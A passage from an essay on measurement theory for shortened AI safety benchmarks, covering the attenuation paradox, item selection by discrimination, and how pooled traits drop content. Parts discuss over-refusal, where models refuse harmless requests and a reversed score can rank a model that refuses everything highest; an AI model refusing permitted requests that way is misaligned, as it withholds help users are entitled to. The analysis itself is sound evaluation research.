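Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* describes how the field responded. Gulliksen left the paradox out of his 1950 textbook. Tucker accepted it in theory but was surprised by how low the best item reliabilities were, and concluded that in practice it is safer for them to be too high than too low. The table is mostly consistent with his conclusion. With 100 items, validity is about 0.02 below its peak at a loading of 0.8 and about 0.05 below it at a loading of 0.3. With ten items, validity is 0.80 even when the items are perfectly correlated, but only 0.61 when their loading is 0.3.

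F. B. Davis argued in 1952 that Tucker's figures gave no reason to prefer items of low reliability, and that reliable items are compatible with efficient measurement. Davis is right if the test maker can vary the difficulty, as the nine-item test shows.

Lord raised the more technical objection that some of the lost validity only reflects the poor fit of a straight line. An ordinary correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, but the relation between trait and score is a curve that flattens at both ends. Lord's monograph shows that a correlation that allows for the curve equals the square root of the reliability, so validity measured this way always rises with reliability and the paradox cannot arise.

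However, this coefficient measures how well the trait predicts the score, and an evaluator needs the reverse. In Tucker's limit case, the trait determines the score completely, yet the score shows only which half of the population a model is in. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) found that the region of paradox gets smaller with the correct curvilinear coefficient but doesn't disappear. He also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in actual tests of achievement and aptitude. He noted in an earlier monograph that loadings above 0.707, where scores begin to pile up at the ends, are rare.

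That reassurance is based on tests taken by people. A loading of 0.707 corresponds to an *a* of about 1.7. If an evaluator keeps only the most discriminating items from a large safety benchmark, those items could exceed that level even if the benchmark's average item is far below it.

In 1956, L. G. Humphreys rejected the assumption that equal differences in score represent equal differences in the trait, and proposed a theory in which scores only rank people. According to Engelhard, this theory resolves the paradox but has anomalies of its own.

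The studies of shortened safety benchmarks measure agreement by rank correlation. Flattening at the ends doesn't affect a rank correlation as long as the models stay in order. Ties do affect it, but less than one might expect. For example, a single perfectly steep item of the right difficulty could separate the top five of ten models from the bottom five and leave each group tied. Its rank correlation with the true order would still be 0.87.

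### Raw scores and estimated trait levels

Another answer is to replace the raw score with an estimate from the Rasch model, an item response model that gives every item the same discrimination and converts the number of passes into an estimated trait level. Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated a 40-item test whose item difficulties spanned two units on the trait scale. He gave it to 1,000 simulated groups of 114 people. Within some groups, trait levels were nearly identical, while in others they had a standard deviation of almost 10.

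As the groups became more varied, the reliability of the raw scores kept rising, but their correlation with the trait levelled off and began to fall once the standard deviation passed 2. The validity of the Rasch estimates declined only after it passed 3. Beyond that, the test was too easy or too hard for many people, and no conversion of their scores could recover the missing information.

Raw-score reliability is misleading here partly because classical test theory treats zero and full marks as exact. In the Rasch model, these are the least informative scores, because an AI model that passes every item could be anywhere on the scale above the hardest item.

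Linacre varied the spread of the group rather than the items, but the effect is similar. An item with *a* = 1 is as steep relative to a group with a standard deviation of 3 as an item with *a* = 3 is relative to a group with a standard deviation of 1. The paradox could therefore arise in a safety benchmark without any change to its items. If the calibration cohort includes models that comply with almost everything and models that refuse almost everything, the scores can look highly reliable while the benchmark barely distinguishes among the models at either end.

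The flattening matters in practice for safety benchmarks because it depends strongly on pass rates. Lord's formulas show that it has little effect for moderately steep items with pass rates near 50%. With a loading of 0.5 and an unlimited number of items, the raw score has a validity of 0.995 if the pass rate is 50%, but only about 0.85 if it is 95%. Keeping items that divide the cohort more evenly therefore helps if people want to interpret the distances between raw scores.

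Spagliardi and colleagues report that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the 1,000 items in the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of adversarial dialogues written by people. The fitted model places these 67 at trait levels from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart. This mainly changes the distances between models, since the order by trait level had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the order by raw score across all six of their benchmarks. The estimated distances at the very top also depend on few failures, because a model with a score of 0.999 failed only one of the 1,000 items.

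### The same trade-off in item response theory

Lord's most lasting answer was that no single validity coefficient can describe a test, because it averages over people whom the test measures with different precision. His index of how well a test discriminates at a particular trait level is the rate at which the average score rises with the trait, divided by the standard deviation of scores at that level. For a test of identical items, the square of this index is the Fisher information.

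Steep items make a test more precise near their own difficulty and less precise farther away. For a model 1.5 units from an item's difficulty, an item with *a* = 4 provides only 0.04 units of information, while one with *a* = 1 provides 0.15. The flatter item is more informative at any distance beyond about 1.1 units.

An item's total information over the whole trait scale equals its *a*. The steep item therefore provides four times as much information in total, but nearly all of it within a narrow band. Whether this is a problem depends on the difficulty of the other items. The next table shows standard errors (lower is better) for four ten-item tests, calculated from the two-parameter model. In two of the tests all the items have a difficulty of 0, and in the other two the difficulties run from −2.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.5.

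| Test of ten items | Model at 0 | Model at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, equal difficulty | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| *a* = 1, spread difficulty | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| *a* = 4, equal difficulty | 0.16 | 1.59 |
| *a* = 4, spread difficulty | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Ten steep items of equal difficulty measure a model with a trait level of 0 extremely well but are nearly useless for a model at 1.5, where their standard error is 1.59, larger than the standard deviation of the trait in the whole population. Equally steep items of varied difficulty measure both models well. With flat items, varying the difficulty makes the estimates slightly worse at both levels.

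Lord found the same for longer tests. He compared five 100-item tests whose items all had loadings of 0.447 (an *a* of about 0.85) and which differed only in how widely their difficulties varied. The test with every item at a 50% pass rate discriminated best at all ability levels from −2.5 to 2.5, a range that includes about 99% of test takers. He suggested that many ordinary tests would improve with a narrower range of difficulty. An evaluator therefore has to spread the difficulty of steep items, but spreading the difficulty of flat items slightly reduces discrimination.

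Equal difficulty is also correct if the test only has to decide whether a model is above or below one particular level. Lord showed that the items should then be ones that a model exactly at that level would pass half the time, whatever the pass rate in the whole population. To pick out the best person of a hundred, for example, a test should use items that the top two candidates would get right about half the time, even if nobody else would get any right.

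### Evidence from two safety benchmarks

The selection rules that Spagliardi and colleagues tested on safety benchmarks differ in how much they let items crowd together at one difficulty. The total-information rule does nothing to prevent crowding, the greedy marginal-information rule discourages it, and the variant that draws from four difficulty bands largely prevents it. If crowding harms short safety tests, agreement with the full benchmark should improve from the first rule to the third.

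It does so on the two benchmarks below. SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories. As before, the figures are average rank correlations with the full benchmark for ten held-out models.

| Selection | SafetyBench, 68 of 11,435 items | Anthropic Red Team, 51 of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Greedy marginal information | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Greedy, spread over difficulty bands | 0.84 | 0.89 |
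| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Random, raw score | 0.70 | 0.78 |

On both benchmarks, the total-information rule did worse than random selection, even though it chose the items that were individually most informative about the calibration models. On Anthropic Red Team, its agreement was 0.68, compared with 0.87 for the greedy rule, which used the same models and the same method of estimating the item parameters. The greedy rule differs only in accounting for what the test already measures, so this is good evidence that the total-information rule picks items that duplicate one another's information. Adaptive testing, which adjusts the difficulty to suit each model, did best of the five methods, which is the pattern that crowding would produce.

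The SafetyBench results are harder to interpret. Spreading the difficulty raised agreement from 0.68 to 0.84, the largest such gain in the study. Crowding doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because adaptive testing should also have avoided it, yet did no better than random selection. Estimation error may be responsible. Only 29 models took SafetyBench, and the researchers set aside ten, leaving 19 for estimating the discrimination of more than eleven thousand items. With so few models, some items will appear steep by luck, and a rule that rewards the square of *a* will favor them. Requiring items from every band of difficulty could limit the damage from such items as well as the crowding. It could also change the mix of topics, if some of the seven categories are harder than others.

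Another result on Anthropic Red Team complicates the crowding explanation. The adapted DISCO method had an agreement of 0.91, equal to adaptive testing, even though it favours pass rates near 50% and might therefore be expected to crowd the items together. One possible reason is that a benchmark on which most models pass nearly everything has so few items near 50% that even the 51 closest vary in difficulty. The difficulties of the items each rule selected would settle this, but Spagliardi and colleagues do not report them. Their results fit the crowding explanation, more convincingly on Anthropic Red Team than on SafetyBench, but do not prove it.

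Spreading the items across difficulty levels sometimes lowered agreement, from 0.88 to 0.84 on AIR-Bench with six items and from 0.90 to 0.84 on SimpleSafetyTests with 20. A six-item test that has to include every band of difficulty uses some of its items at levels where they distinguish few models. On the other benchmarks in the study, the two greedy rules differed by at most 0.02.

### A different claim with the same name

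Some later authors use the term "attenuation paradox" for a loss of content. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022) applies it to selecting highly correlated items, which leaves a less diverse set that probably represents a narrower part of the construct. This can happen, but Gulliksen and Tucker found a different effect. In the derivation above, every item measures the same single trait, so there is no other content to lose. Validity falls only because the items divide the models at the same place.

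Selecting items to predict an outside outcome also conflicts with selecting them for reliability. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, point out that a total score predicts an outcome best when its items correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another. They used 242 patients' answers to ten questions about depression to build two five-item questionnaires, one for reliability and the other for predicting a clinical diagnosis. The two shared only one question. The questionnaire built for prediction included the question that agreed least with the rest. Such a question can add information that the others miss, but a rule that selects for agreement between items would discard it.

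The attenuation paradox and the loss of content coverage need different remedies. If a benchmark measures a single trait, choosing items across a wider range of difficulty largely removes the paradox, but it can't restore content that selecting for discrimination has left out.

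## How selection removes content when a benchmark measures several things

An item's discrimination depends on what the evaluator compares the item with. The item-total correlation uses the total score, and the two-parameter model uses a single trait *θ* fitted to all the responses. If the items measure several traits, both the total and *θ* mostly reflect the trait with the most items. Items for that trait then get higher discrimination values than equally good items for other traits, and a short test made of the items with the highest values may entirely leave out traits that had fewer items.

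### A pool with three traits

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which 60 measure trait A, 20 measure trait B and 20 measure trait C. A might be refusing harmful requests, B protecting private data, and C telling the truth. Item scores are standardized to a variance of 1. Two items for the same trait correlate at 0.30, and each pair of traits correlates at 0.20. Every item measures its own trait equally well, correlating with it at √0.30, or about 0.55. Two items for different traits therefore correlate at 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

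An item's covariance with the total score is the sum of its covariances with all 100 items, including itself:

$$\text{A item: } 1 + 59(0.30) + 40(0.06) = 21.1$$

$$\text{B or C item: } 1 + 19(0.30) + 80(0.06) = 11.5$$

Adding these covariances over all the items gives the variance of the total, 60 × 21.1 + 40 × 11.5 = 1,726, so the standard deviation is 41.5. Dividing each covariance by this standard deviation gives item-total correlations of 0.51 for the A items and 0.28 for the B and C items. An evaluator who keeps the 40 items with the highest correlations will keep only A items.

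The gap arises only because each A item has 59 others like it in the pool and each B item has 19. Improving a B item can't close the gap, because even an item that measured B without error would have an item-total correlation of 0.48, which is lower than that of an ordinary A item.

The table compares the resulting test with 40-item tests chosen in two other ways. Coefficient alpha is a common estimate of reliability. For *k* standardized items, it is *k*/(*k* − 1) times (1 − *k*/*V*), where *V* is the variance of the test score. The last column assumes that the benchmark should give the three traits equal weight.

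| Test | Items from A, B and C | Coefficient alpha | Correlation with the full benchmark | Correlation with A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 60, 20, 20 | 0.952 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Highest item-total correlations | 40, 0, 0 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Same proportions as the full benchmark | 24, 8, 8 | 0.886 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Nearly equal numbers | 14, 13, 13 | 0.863 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Every item has the same covariance with the target A + B + C, so the total score on any 40 items has a covariance of 30.67 with the target. The target's standard deviation is 2.05. The tests differ only in the standard deviation of their own scores, which is 22.54 for the 40 A items and 17.12 for the proportional test. The correlation with the target is therefore 30.67 / (22.54 × 2.05) = 0.66 for the A items and 30.67 / (17.12 × 2.05) = 0.87 for the proportional test. The A items correlate more strongly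 with one another, which widens the spread of scores and raises alpha. But the extra spread is all variation in A, so the score correlates less with the target.

Correlation with the full benchmark doesn't show whether selection has removed content. The test with only A items and the test with nearly equal numbers both correlate with the full benchmark at 0.90, although one follows the target far better. Spagliardi and colleagues use a rank correlation of 0.90 as their threshold for a short test. If the scores are normally distributed, the A-only test has a rank correlation of 0.89, so it would almost meet that threshold even though its correlation with trait B is only 0.19.

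How much this matters depends on what the benchmark should measure. If its developers wanted A to count for 60% of the score, the A-only test would correlate with their target at 0.89 and the proportional test at 0.95. The loss also shrinks if the traits are closely related, because the A items then predict most of what the missing items would have measured. If the traits correlate at 0.80 and the target weights them equally, selection still takes only A items, but the A-only test correlates with the target at 0.90 and the proportional test at 0.96.

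Fitting a single trait makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the correlations are those between the models' underlying response tendencies, as in the derivation of the attenuation paradox. The single factor that best reproduces them, by least squares, has loadings of 0.54 on the A items and 0.17 on the others. These correspond to discriminations of about 1.10 and 0.28 in the two-parameter model. An item's peak Fisher information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an A item's peak is about fifteen times as high as a B item's. Adaptive testing doesn't correct this, because it matches the items' difficulty to the model but still uses the same *θ*.

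### How many traits safety benchmarks measure

The example would matter little in practice if safety benchmarks measured only one trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether they do, using the eight benchmarks in their study. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each of 134 models eight trait estimates. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables that could reproduce the correlations among the eight estimates.

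One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, whereas a close fit is conventionally below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The three-factor solution was the first to pass the conventional threshold on another index of fit. It groups the benchmarks as follows, with item counts that exclude the items Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed before fitting.

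| Trait | Benchmarks | Items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 2,728 | 54% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 1,619 | 32% |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 720 | 14% |

The trait estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with those from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness is nearly independent of truthfulness (0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65). A pool of all eight benchmarks would therefore resemble the invented pool, with one large trait and two smaller ones, except that OR-Bench-Hard would measure the largest trait in the opposite direction.

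An evaluator couldn't have worked out these groups from the benchmarks' stated purposes. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but they belong to different factors. The third factor may also partly reflect the scoring method, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text.

The evidence for more than one trait is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four traits directly to 5,055 items. A second trait improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' responses by 14,718, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Two traits scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They treat at least two traits as the robust conclusion and describe their factor names as summaries, not validated constructs.

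A single benchmark can also measure several traits. Stewart and colleagues studied the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items, of which 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses and tested how well different statistical models predicted them. A statistical model with a separate trait for each kind of item gave the hidden responses an average probability of 77% (geometric mean), compared with 72% for the best single-trait model.

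The single-trait version of the two-parameter model, which Spagliardi and colleagues also used on HarmBench, did much worse, at 63%. A simpler single-trait model that gave every item the same discrimination reached 72%, so some of the shortfall must come from estimation problems rather than missing traits. Here, letting discrimination vary between items, which selection relies on, made the predictions worse.

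The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79. The copyright trait correlates at 0.45 with the direct trait and 0.60 with the contextual one. If all items measured their own trait equally well and correlated at 0.30 within each group, as in the invented pool, the item-total correlations would be 0.51 for direct requests, 0.50 for contextual requests and 0.40 for copyright, so selection would remove copyright items first.

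Some evaluators might welcome the loss of the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, not on whether it judges a request harmful. If the benchmark is meant to measure refusal of dangerous requests, dropping these items could make it more valid. But the selection rule doesn't take this into account. It would treat 100 items about an essential behaviour the same way if their responses had the same correlations with the rest.

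Separating the other two kinds of request matters less. After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five of their random splits, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. They also found that most pairs of harm topics other than copyright correlated at about 0.65 to 0.85, so a HarmBench subset that overrepresents some of these topics may still rank models well across the others, as in the example with traits that correlate at 0.80.

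The selection results on HarmBench fit this picture only loosely. With 17 items, the total-information rule did worse than random selection, and the adapted Anchor Points method did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the full benchmark. Anchor Points groups items by the correlations between their results, rather than scoring them against a total or a fitted trait, so items for a smaller trait can form their own group. But on Anthropic Red Team with 51 items, Anchor Points had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.91 for adaptive testing.

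A single scale can also hide differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched the models on one overall estimate of refusal, the two groups had different pass rates on 13 items. When they matched them separately for each kind of request, only one such item remained. A short test that included several of the 13 could favour one developer's models. Stewart and colleagues caution that separate matching may absorb real differences between the developers, and that the groups are small.

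### What a single trait does to over-refusal items

An item usually has low discrimination if it measures a trait that few other items in the pool measure. An over-refusal item in a pool of mostly harmful requests can even have negative discrimination, because the models that refuse the most harmful requests also tend to refuse the most harmless ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one trait to all their items, the average loading was +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. In that fit, a model with a high *θ* refuses a lot, including requests it should answer.

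If the fitting procedure allows negative discriminations, the over-refusal items can survive selection, because Fisher information depends on *a*². An item with *a* = −1.5 is as informative as one with *a* = 1.5. But the short test then scores these items backwards. Each harmless request that a model answers lowers its estimated trait level, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest estimate.

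Spagliardi and colleagues' procedure allows only positive discriminations. It can therefore only give a reversed item a discrimination near zero, and selection drops the item because it is almost uninformative. An evaluator who follows Linacre's advice to remove items with negative item-total correlations gets the same result. Either way, the short test contains only harmful requests, and a model that refuses everything again gets the highest score. Spagliardi and colleagues avoided this problem because they fitted each benchmark separately and none of their six benchmarks is an over-refusal test. It would arise if someone applied their procedure to a pool that mixed harmful requests with a smaller number of harmless ones.

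Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard makes the discriminations positive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared seven ways of averaging benchmarks, and the average that used this reversed scoring was the easiest to recover from 25 items. They found that an average was easier to recover from a few items when its component benchmarks correlated more strongly. The reversed average is easy to recover because it measures only strictness. It doesn't measure safe and useful behaviour, since it counts unnecessary refusals in a model's favour.

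An evaluator who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones needs either two scores or one score with deliberately chosen weights. When benchmarks separate in this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the traits separately and justifying the weights in any average.

### Selecting within each trait

A supporter of selection for discrimination can reply that the problem comes from pooling items for different traits. If the evaluator first identifies the traits and then selects the best items for each, an item for a small trait competes only with other items for that trait. In the invented pool, the discriminations would be equal within each trait, and the evaluator could choose 14, 13 and 13 items from the three traits. That test follows the equally weighted target better than the full benchmark does (0.94 against 0.90), because the full benchmark gives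 A too much weight.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built their three fixed 25-item tests this way, one for each factor. The truthfulness test's ranking of held-out models had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on TruthfulQA. The correlation fell to 0.60 when they used the same number of items in a single pooled test for all the benchmarks.

The drop supports selecting within traits but doesn't isolate the mechanism in the A, B and C example. A pooled test of the same length has to divide its items among eight benchmarks, so TruthfulQA would probably get fewer items even if an evaluator chose items at random, and that alone could cause some of the loss. The comparison also covers only one benchmark. A cleaner experiment would give TruthfulQA the same number of items in both tests and change only whether the evaluator measured discrimination against truthfulness or a pooled trait.

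Selecting within traits also requires the evaluator to know what the traits are. With 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not settle whether there were two or three, and many benchmarks have results from far fewer models. The problem can also recur at a finer level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat HarmBench as a measure of one trait, refusal, while Stewart and colleagues found several traits within it. The two analyses used different versions of the benchmark. The 296 items in the refusal test are about the number left after removing the copyright prompts, so that test may have avoided the clearest division. But any small group of items within a trait, such as requests about one rare kind of harm, is in the same position within that trait as B was within the whole pool.

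### How many categories a short test can reach

A short test loses some coverage simply because it has fewer prompts than the benchmark has categories. AIR-Bench labels each of its 5,694 prompts with one of 314 risk categories, the lowest level of its classification. A test of six prompts can therefore cover at most six categories, or about 2% of the total. An adaptive test may give each model different prompts, so ten models could cover up to 60 categories between them, but each model's result would still rest on at most six.

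This limit applies equally to random prompts, and it doesn't make the ranking wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues found high agreement using six adaptive items, which suggests that the models rank similarly in most categories. But the six prompts can't support claims about the individual categories they miss.

A subset's score can agree closely with the full score even when the subset leaves out whole categories, because each category contributes so little to the full score. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per category. A model that failed all 18 in one category would lose only 0.3 percentage points on the full benchmark, often too little to change its rank, even if the category were as serious as helping someone build a weapon.

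Including every category takes at least 314 prompts, which is 5.5% of the benchmark. A random sample of 314 prompts would reach only about 200 categories if they were all the same size. Requiring one prompt from each category would still cut the number of prompts by over 94%, compared with 99.9% for a six-prompt test. But one pass or fail is weak evidence about a category, so even the 314-prompt test would mainly check the overall level of safety across a wide range of harms.

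### When selection does not narrow a test

The case for selection is strongest when every item in the pool measures the same trait. According to McDonald's *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (2003), if all the items load equally on a single factor, it doesn't matter which ones the test maker removes. If the loadings differ, keeping the items with the most information gives the most reliable test of a given length. Both results assume that the subset estimates the same quantity as the full set. Without that assumption, removing an item may change what the test measures. Selecting from a one-trait pool can still cause the attenuation paradox, but the short test measures the same trait as the long one.

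The usual theory of shortening tests therefore requires unidimensionality, meaning that a single trait underlies the responses, and an evaluator can't confirm this from a high alpha. Hattie, in *Methodology Review*, describes a ten-item test that Green, Lissitz and Mulaik constructed from five unrelated factors. Each item took 45% of its variance from each of two factors, and no two items had the same pair. Fifteen of the 45 correlations between items were zero, but alpha was 0.811. The average correlation was 0.30, so ten items that measured one trait and all correlated at 0.30 would have the same alpha. In the invented pool of A, B and C items, alpha was 0.952 for the full benchmark and 0.945 for the 40 A items, even though the full benchmark measures three traits and the A items measure only one. Hattie concludes that it may be more useful to examine what a fitted item response model leaves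 unexplained.

Hattie reports an argument by the psychologist J. P. Guilford that a test of two abilities, such as an arithmetic reasoning test, may count as unidimensional if every item measures both. A safety benchmark could be similar if every prompt required a model both to recognize a disguised harmful request and to refuse it. If all the items drew on the two abilities in the same proportions, there would be no items testing only recognition or only refusal to select, and both abilities would remain in the short test.

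Selection also does no harm to content if the items it removes duplicate items it keeps. If a benchmark has ten rewordings of one phishing request, keeping only one of them loses almost no content. But selecting items by their correlation with the total score doesn't reliably remove duplicates. In the invented pool, suppose that five of the B items are rewordings of one prompt and correlate with one another at 0.90 instead of 0.30. Their item-total correlations rise from 0.28 to 0.33, which ranks them above the other B items. An evaluator who kept the five B items with the highest correlations would keep all five rewordings and lose the 15 distinct prompts.

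Selection is also safer when each trait has the same number of items. If the invented pool had equal numbers of equally good items for A, B and C, all the items would have the same item-total correlation. Selection would then not systematically favor any trait, although random differences could still leave a very short test unbalanced.

Finally, a set of items can appear to measure one trait even when its content varies widely. Hattie discusses ten items that test different abilities, each at the level of a different school grade from 1 to 10. If ten children took the test, one average pupil from each grade, the results would very probably form a perfect scale, with each child passing every item up to their own grade and failing the rest. Hattie suggests calling this single dimension "development". Dropping some items would hardly affect the order of these ten children, but it would remove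 entire abilities from the test. The same items might reveal several traits in a different group, such as ten children from the same grade with different strengths.

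## Measured changes in test content, and their dependence on the models tested

Selecting for discrimination removed two of three traits from an invented pool of items, but real pools might lose less. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Item Selection Techniques* (Cox, 1964) measured the effect on 379 multiple-choice science questions from three end-of-term examinations at Michigan State University.

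Three judges sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they required, using four categories from Benjamin Bloom's *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*: knowledge (mostly recall), comprehension, application and analysis. The judges agreed on about 80% of the questions at first and settled the rest after consulting a subject expert. Cox then drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from the students who had taken all three examinations, and selected the 100 questions that discriminated best, separately for each sex.

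He did this with two indices. The Difference index is the upper-minus-lower index, with 27% of the students in each group. The Davis index approximates an item's correlation with the total score and depends less on the pass rate. He also repeated the selection using only the 270 highest-scoring or 270 lowest-scoring students of each sex.

| Students | Index | Knowledge | Comprehension | Application | Analysis | *p* |
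|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool of 379 | | 27% | 29% | 24% | 20% | |
| All men | Davis | 24% | 38% | 18% | 20% | 0.10 |
| | Difference | 22% | 40% | 21% | 17% | 0.05 |
| All women | Davis | 24% | 29% | 31% | 16% | 0.23 |
| | Difference | 20% | 36% | 27% | 17% | 0.12 |
| High-scoring men | Davis | 32% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 0.03 |
| | Difference | 32% | 29% | 29% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Low-scoring men | Davis | 23% | 28% | 27% | 22% | 0.66 |
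| | Difference | 26% | 29% | 26% | 19% | 0.95 |
| High-scoring women | Davis | 23% | 35% | 26% | 16% | 0.29 |
| | Difference | 23% | 41% | 23% | 13% | 0.01 |
| Low-scoring women | Davis | 30% | 33% | 21% | 16% | 0.42 |
| | Difference | 30% | 33% | 21% | 16% | 0.42 |

For all men, comprehension rose from 29% of the pool to 38% or 40% of the selected test. The largest relative loss was in analysis, which fell by half among high-scoring men. No category disappeared, so the effect was much milder than in the invented pool.

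### Whether chance could explain the shifts

Cox concluded that statistical selection biases the content of a test, but he reported the percentages without a significance test. The last column of the table adds a chi-squared test that compares the 100 selected questions with the 279 rejected ones. Here *p* is the probability that a random selection would differ from the pool at least as much as the actual selection did.

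A random selection of 100 questions would include about 21 to 37 comprehension questions 95% of the time, so the 38 and 40 chosen for men are just outside the expected range. Four of the twelve tests have *p* below 0.05. None has *p* below 0.004, the threshold set by the usual correction for twelve comparisons, but that correction is too strict here because the comparisons overlap. For men, the two indices chose 80 of the same questions. The counts alone are therefore only moderate evidence of a systematic bias.

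The averages for the whole pool give some further support. Comprehension questions had the highest average Difference index among both men (22.3, compared with 19.0 to 20.0 for the other categories) and women (23.2, compared with 20.2 to 21.3). The men and women were separate samples, so chance in which students were drawn is unlikely to explain the result. But both groups answered the same 110 comprehension questions, so it is unclear whether comprehension questions generally discriminate better or this department happened to write good ones.

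Someone using the shortened test might not care about the difference. If 40 of its 100 questions test comprehension, it gives comprehension more weight than the course examiners intended, whatever the reason.

A small difference in average discrimination between categories is enough to cause a shift like this because selection keeps only the questions that discriminate best. Among men, comprehension questions discriminated better than the others by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, with the standard deviation estimated from the gap between the selected questions' average and the pool's. If discrimination is normally distributed with the same spread in every category, that difference would raise comprehension questions from 29% of the pool to 37% of the top 26%, close to what Cox found. They would make up 47% of the top 1% and 53% of the top 0.1%.

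Short safety tests are this selective. Six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts are about 0.1% of the benchmark, while Cox kept 26% of his questions. If prompts about one kind of harm are slightly more discriminating than the rest, the content could shift much more than it did in his study. He also expected larger shifts from a more typical pool, because his questions were of unusually even and high quality.

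### Category shares in compressed AI benchmarks

Researchers have made similar counts for at least one AI capabilities benchmark. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) selected prompts by their text, without using any model's responses. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked prompts whose embeddings were close together. They then looked for the largest set of prompts with no links between them.

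In one example, this reduced 1,000 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to 281. Mathematics fell from 12.5% of the prompts to 6.4%, and physics from 11.8% to 6.4%. Biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%, and health from 5.6% to 9.6%. The method therefore kept about 18 of 125 mathematics prompts but 33 of 59 biology prompts.

The rankings of 66 models hardly changed at mild levels of pruning, including the one in this example. Rankings from the subsets had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with those from the full benchmark, so an evaluator who checked only the rankings would not notice that one subject's share had halved and another's had doubled. The new mix is more even across categories than the mix in 92 to 99% of random subsets of the same size, but Kjorvezir and colleagues don't claim that it is better. A benchmark's developers may have wanted more mathematics than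 biology. Since this method doesn't use discrimination, the results can't show what selecting for discrimination would do to MMLU-Pro.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tested the connection between ranking and coverage more directly, using 12 whole benchmarks of capabilities such as mathematics and following instructions. His measure, spectral coverage, is

$$f(T) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_T \Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

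where *Σ* is the matrix of correlations between the benchmarks' scores, *T* is the chosen subset, and *P*<sub>T</sub> is the projection onto the directions that the chosen benchmarks' correlations span. The result is the share of the variation in models' scores that lies in those directions. It is 1 if the subset spans all the variation and smaller if some variation lies in directions the subset misses.

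Wang drew 200 random subsets of six benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.09 (*p* = 0.19) between a subset's spectral coverage and its agreement with the full ranking. With 200 subsets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.23, so among subsets of this size, preserving the ranking is at most weakly related to good coverage.

The relation between coverage and ranking depended on the size of the subset. When Wang chose two benchmarks for their coverage, their ranking agreed with the full one better than that of two random benchmarks (a Kendall correlation of 0.71 against an average of 0.53). With seven benchmarks, the two methods were about equal, at 0.77 and 0.79. Spectral coverage also differs from construct coverage, because it depends on how scores correlate among the models tested and not on the content of the benchmarks. If two kinds of harm had perfectly correlated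 scores, a subset could omit one of them and still have full spectral coverage.

A more practical measure would compare each model's strengths and weaknesses before and after the test is compressed. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) defines two such checks for multilingual benchmarks. The first ranks the groups of items by a single model's scores, on the full test and on the short one, and correlates the two rankings. The second is whether the short test identifies the groups in which the model does worst. A short safety test could preserve the overall ranking of models and still fail the second check, for example by not showing that a model's weakest area is privacy.

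Direct evidence is missing for safety benchmarks. It would be a count of the prompts in each harm category before and after selection for discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report such counts, and Spagliardi and colleagues judged their short tests by rank agreement. *Jailbreak Distillation* reports the nearest result: choosing prompts by how many models they jailbroke reduced the coverage of harmful goals, but that rule doesn't select for discrimination.

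A useful count would need random subsets for comparison, since any short test misses some categories. For instance, a random sample of 25 of HarmBench's 296 refusal items would miss a 30-item category entirely about 6% of the time. Chance could explain one selected test that lacked the category, but it would be a poor explanation if most selected tests lacked it across many splits of the models.

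### The same items in different groups

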